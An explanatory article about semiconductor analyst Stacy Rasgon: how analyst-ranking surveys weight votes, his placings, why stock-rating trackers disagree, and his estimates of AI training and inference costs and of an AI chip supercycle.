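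In 2025, 4,430 people at 1,705 asset management firms voted in Extel's rankings, according to Bank of America's *BofA Global Research Awards Information* (2026). They ranked research firms in each sector and separately rated individual analysts. Extel weighted each vote by the rating the voter gave and by how much the voter's firm paid in US trading commissions.

The weighting can change which analyst wins. In a simplified example, one large firm pays $40 million a year in commissions and gives Analyst A five stars and Analyst B three. Ten small firms pay $2 million each, or $20 million in total, and give A three stars and B five. If the score is commissions (in millions) times stars, A gets 40 × 5 + 20 × 3 = 260 and B gets 40 × 3 + 20 × 5 = 220. A wins, although ten of the eleven firms preferred B.

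Extel also names runners-up, whose scores must be within 35% of the third-place score. If third place scored 200, a runner-up would need at least 130.

The survey used to weight votes by the assets each firm managed. DeLuca (2025) writes in the Extel article *A Resilient Year in America Equities Research* that the 2025 survey was the seventh since that changed. Rasgon's placings up to 2015 therefore reflect the views of the largest investors, while later ones give more weight to investors who pay brokers the most.

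Voters also want different things from analysts. For *Hedge Funds Give These U.S. Equity Analysts Top Marks* (2016), Institutional Investor recalculated that year's results using only the votes of 1,217 hedge fund managers. In 20 sectors, the hedge funds' favourite was not the overall winner. Hedge funds can bet that a share price will fall, so they want to hear the case against a company even when the analyst recommends it. Kenneth Usdin, who covers banks at Jefferies, said they also wanted access to executives and attention to detail, as traditional funds do. Benjamin Swinburne of Morgan Stanley said analysts get "a thumbs-up" when their stock calls work.

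Brokers campaign for votes too. In *2026 Extel All-America Research Survey* (2026), Wells Fargo asked clients for a "five-star vote" to recognise its analysts, its salespeople and the staff who arrange meetings with executives. A high ranking shows that paying clients found an analyst useful, perhaps for a forecast or a phone call, and some may have ignored the stock ratings.

### His placings and what clients praised

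Fund managers named Rasgon a Rising Star in 2010 and 2011. He first made the All-America team in 2012, as a runner-up, then came second in 2013, third in 2014 and first in 2015. Extel ranked him third in 2024, according to his biography at The Wall Street Transcript, which publishes interviews with analysts.

Some biographies credit Rasgon with two extra years on Institutional Investor's All-America Research Team. SEMI's *Stacy A. Rasgon, Bernstein Research*, written for a 2023 conference, lists him on the team every year since 2010, but Institutional Investor's own profiles from 2013, 2014 and 2015 all date his debut to 2012. The mistake is easy to make because Baker, who wrote the 2013 profile, called him an "All-America Research Team Rising Star" for 2010 and 2011.

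SEMI also credits him with "numerous" first places but doesn't list the years. He had only one by the end of 2015, so any others before the conference must have come between 2016 and 2022. The Wall Street Transcript gives no placing for 2025, although it lists a May 2026 interview with him. He may have missed the top three, or its biography of him may be out of date.

These results are for chip companies only. In 2014 Institutional Investor ranked analysts of semiconductor capital equipment separately, and Rasgon wasn't in the top three on that list.

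Rasgon covered far fewer companies than his closest rivals. John Pitzer of Credit Suisse, who came second in 2014, covered 24 US chip companies, according to Institutional Investor's *The 2014 All-America Research Team* (2014). Vivek Arya of Bank of America Merrill Lynch, who came third in 2015, covered 19. Rasgon covered seven and then eight, which gave him more time for each company and for research on the whole industry.

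Clients liked that research. One portfolio manager told Baker that Rasgon's "Silicon Wars" work, about large changes ahead for the chip industry, was the most "forward-thinking and differentiated" in years. Rasgon argued at the time that if progress in fitting more transistors onto a chip slowed, the industry could survive by focusing on saving power, which would help some chip and equipment companies and hurt others.

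Another client praised him for separating the industry's short-term cycle from the causes of its long-term growth. In 2015, a client told Institutional Investor that he was "not afraid to challenge consensus thinking" and praised his criticism of executive pay. The magazine quoted only supporters, so the comments don't show why others didn't vote for him.

### Whether ranked analysts pick better stocks

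Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, attacked the winners at the survey's first awards ceremony in 2002. He was investigating conflicts of interest in Wall Street research and had commissioned a study that called the ranked analysts terrible stock pickers, according to Institutional Investor's *The Spitzer Spitball*.

In *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, Emery and Li (2009) examined rankings from 1993 to 2005 and concluded that they were largely "popularity contests" in which recognition mattered more than performance. In the year after analysts made the magazine's list, their recommendations and earnings forecasts weren't significantly different from other analysts'.

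Fang and Yasuda (2014) studied the same question in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appeared on the investment blog Crossing Wall Street (2011), they found that All-America analysts' recommendations beat others' by more than 7% a year between 1994 and 2009, after adjusting for risk. The gap existed before the analysts made the team, so fame alone can't explain it, and voters may have recognised analysts who were already good.

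Both studies averaged the results of many analysts, so neither shows how good Rasgon's own calls are. Some awards do use measured results. In 2018, for example, Thomson Reuters gave its top prize for earnings estimates to Toshiya Hari, who covered chip stocks at Goldman Sachs (Thomson Reuters, 2018).

### Why ratings trackers disagree

Several websites try to score Rasgon's record, but they disagree on how many stocks he has told investors to sell. MarketBeat's *Stacy Rasgon Analyst Performance* covers ten years of ratings but shows his success rate only to subscribers. TipRanks' *Stacy Rasgon Profile* gives the split of his ratings in percentages, which the table converts to counts.

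| Tracker | Buy | Hold | Sell | Profitable calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketBeat | 35 | 59 | 42 | – |
| TipRanks | 186 | 183 | 105 | 125 of 199 (63%) |
| 13Foresight, June 2026 | 114 | 60 | 2 | 18 of 25 (72%) |

Part of the difference comes from what each site counts. MarketBeat adds an entry when Rasgon changes a price target or repeats his view, even if the rating stays the same. His long-standing Underperform rating on Intel could therefore have produced many sell entries.

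13Foresight lists only two sell ratings for Rasgon, and at least one probably isn't his, because it is for Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, and he covers US companies. The site also lists him as the source of ratings on Renesas, Hoya and several European chip companies, which other Bernstein analysts probably cover. It seems to omit most of his negative notes on Intel.

Success rates have a different problem because TipRanks and 13Foresight count a call as successful if it made money over a year, while Bernstein rates stocks against the S&P 500. Rasgon rated Analog Devices Market-Perform in August 2025, and 13Foresight showed a 78.3% gain by the following June. If that gain lasted the full year, the rating would be wrong under the margins Bernstein published in 2022 unless the index had also risen by at least 63%.

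Rasgon's measured returns also depend on the holding period. 13Foresight shows a return of 33.2% on a 2019 Apple rating after one year, but 162.6% after two. TipRanks measured returns over three months for its 2017 ranking of analysts and uses one year on Rasgon's profile. Fintool, another financial website, reports that stocks reached more than 90% of his price targets. That figure presumably includes stocks that reached the target briefly and then fell.

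A few large gains can also raise an average. TipRanks gives Rasgon an average return of 24.5% across 199 calls. His best, a buy rating on Nvidia in March 2023, gained 256.3% in a year and accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of that average.

The gap between TipRanks' 63% and 13Foresight's 72% means little. At TipRanks' rate, about 16 of 13Foresight's 25 calls would have made money, and 18 did. A fairer test would start with Bernstein's record of Rasgon's rating changes, count each change once and compare the stock with the S&P 500 over the following year.

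### Explaining chips in public

Rasgon also explains the industry to people who don't buy his research. In early 2021 he was a guest on the podcast Odd Lots, and co-host Joe Weisenthal later recalled that Rasgon was probably the first guest in the show's exploration of chips. He spoke at SEMI's strategy symposium in 2023 and took part in a panel there in 2025. He talked to The Wall Street Transcript about tariffs in May 2025 and about equipment makers a year later. The CNBC interview about the Nvidia downgrade in November 2026 was almost certainly with him.

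Rasgon was the guest on *AI's Endless Summer*, the third episode of Bernstein's podcast *In the Know*. He explained the technology behind ChatGPT, ending with the mathematics.

He gave a similar lesson in the 2023 Odd Lots episode *Inside the Battle for Chips That Will Power Artificial Intelligence*, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He asked listeners to imagine a box with a billion knobs on its side that takes in pictures and indicates whether each one shows a cat. Someone trains the box by feeding in a picture, checking the answer and adjusting the knobs, then repeating this until the box is usually right. They then lock the knobs and use the box on new pictures, which is called inference.

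The knobs stand for the model's parameters. Some are weights, which set how strongly one artificial neuron affects the next, and others are biases, which set how much input a neuron needs before it fires. During training, a process called backpropagation works backwards from each error to calculate how much to adjust each parameter. Most of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, which suits GPUs.

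### The $80 million estimate

Weisenthal wanted to know what it would cost to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Odd Lots' *Transcript* records Rasgon's estimate. Training had taken about 3 × 10²³ operations, supposedly on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, which cost about $8,000 each:

10,000 × $8,000 = $80 million

Rasgon said people were quoting a figure of 10,000 chips for training ChatGPT once. His own calculation suggested 3,000 to 4,000 chips, which would have cost $24 million to $32 million, but he thought 10,000 was the right order of magnitude.

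The sum is the price of the chips, which their owner can use again. The formula leaves out the number of operations, so with 20,000 chips it would give $160 million for the same amount of computing, even though the training could finish in about half the time.

Rasgon recognised that the hardware could be reused, and imagined a company retraining the model every two weeks, about 25 times a year. If the chips lasted four years, they would complete 100 training runs, and each run's share of their price would be $800,000. The schedule is plausible, because finishing in two weeks would require each of the 10,000 chips to do about 25 trillion operations a second, roughly a fifth of the V100's advertised peak for this kind of work.

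The $800,000 isn't the full cost of a run either, because it leaves out servers, networking, electricity, staff and failed experiments. But unlike the $80 million figure, the calculation separates how much money a newcomer needs at the start from how much each new model costs once the equipment is in place.

Rasgon expected inference to become the larger business, because its computing needs grow with every query. He estimated that a typical answer of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 400 quadrillion operations, which looks far too high. A common rule of thumb, two operations per parameter for each token, gives 175 trillion for the same answer from a model with ChatGPT's 175 billion parameters. His conclusion still holds with the lower figure, because at 10 billion queries a day, roughly Google's search volume, inference would use as much computing as the original training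 in about four hours.

He was also right that Nvidia had room to grow, though he underestimated how much. Its data-centre business then had sales of about $15 billion a year, and Huang had suggested an eventual market of $300 billion, which Rasgon said had seemed "kind of crazy". By November 2026 he expected Nvidia alone to pass $300 billion in one fiscal year.

### A possible supercycle

In June 2026 Rasgon discussed the AI boom on TechSurge, a podcast from the venture capital firm Celesta Capital. According to firesidealpha, in *Battle for the AI Data Center*, he described four kinds of chip cycle:

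- In a supply cycle, a shortage raises prices and manufacturers add capacity. Customers who can't get enough chips order more than they need, so when the new capacity opens, much of the demand disappears. These cycles are common in memory chips and usually last about four years.
- An inventory cycle lasts a few quarters. Customers use up their stocks of chips when sales dip and refill them later, which turns small changes in sales into larger changes in chip orders.
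- A product cycle affects one supplier, which might win or lose a place in the next iPhone.
- A demand cycle starts when customers really do need many more chips.

Rasgon thought AI had started the largest and fastest demand cycle he had ever seen. He had heard people talk about "supercycles" throughout his career, and he thought this was perhaps the first real one.

Shortages had spread from GPUs to memory, manufacturing equipment, networking and even ordinary processors. Memory was especially scarce because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. A gigabyte of it takes about four times as much silicon as a gigabyte of standard memory, so a new factory adds less memory than its size suggests.

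He didn't think the boom was a bubble, partly because equipment makers couldn't deliver more machines until their customers had built clean rooms for them. That limits how fast the industry can overbuild. But his own account of supply cycles is a reason for caution, since customers facing a shortage may be ordering more chips than they need.

The larger question for Rasgon was whether AI companies could earn back what they spent. Nvidia gets paid when a customer trains a model, but the customer earns nothing until people pay to use it, so he watched AI companies' revenue. In 鲍's Chinese account of the interview, *伯恩斯坦资深分析师：这是职业生涯第一次真正的“芯片超级周期”，“瓶颈”才是造富机器*, he recalled Anthropic's annualised revenue rising from about $9 billion in December to $30 billion in April. That growth shows that people will pay for inference, but not that they get their money's worth. Rasgon pointed out that some companies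 were spending more on AI than they had spent on the employees it was meant to replace.

Electricity could set another limit. Huang had predicted that companies would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. Rasgon and a Bernstein colleague who covers electrical equipment calculated that US power capacity would have to grow by about 5% a year for ten years, or 63% in total. This sounded reasonable to Rasgon, but his colleague thought it was unachievable.

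Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects larger gains from software. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argued that engineers could combine several twofold improvements into a hundredfold one by designing the model, its low-level code and the chip together. If so, the same chips and electricity could do far more work, and the shortages Rasgon described would matter less. But cheaper AI might attract enough new users to bring the shortages back, as Rasgon's 2023 argument about falling costs implies.

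Patel expects inference to become a bigger market than oil. He and Rasgon disagree more directly about Nvidia's advantage. In 2023 Rasgon credited much of it to CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's chips. Patel thinks Nvidia's supposed "CUDA moat" never really came from CUDA.
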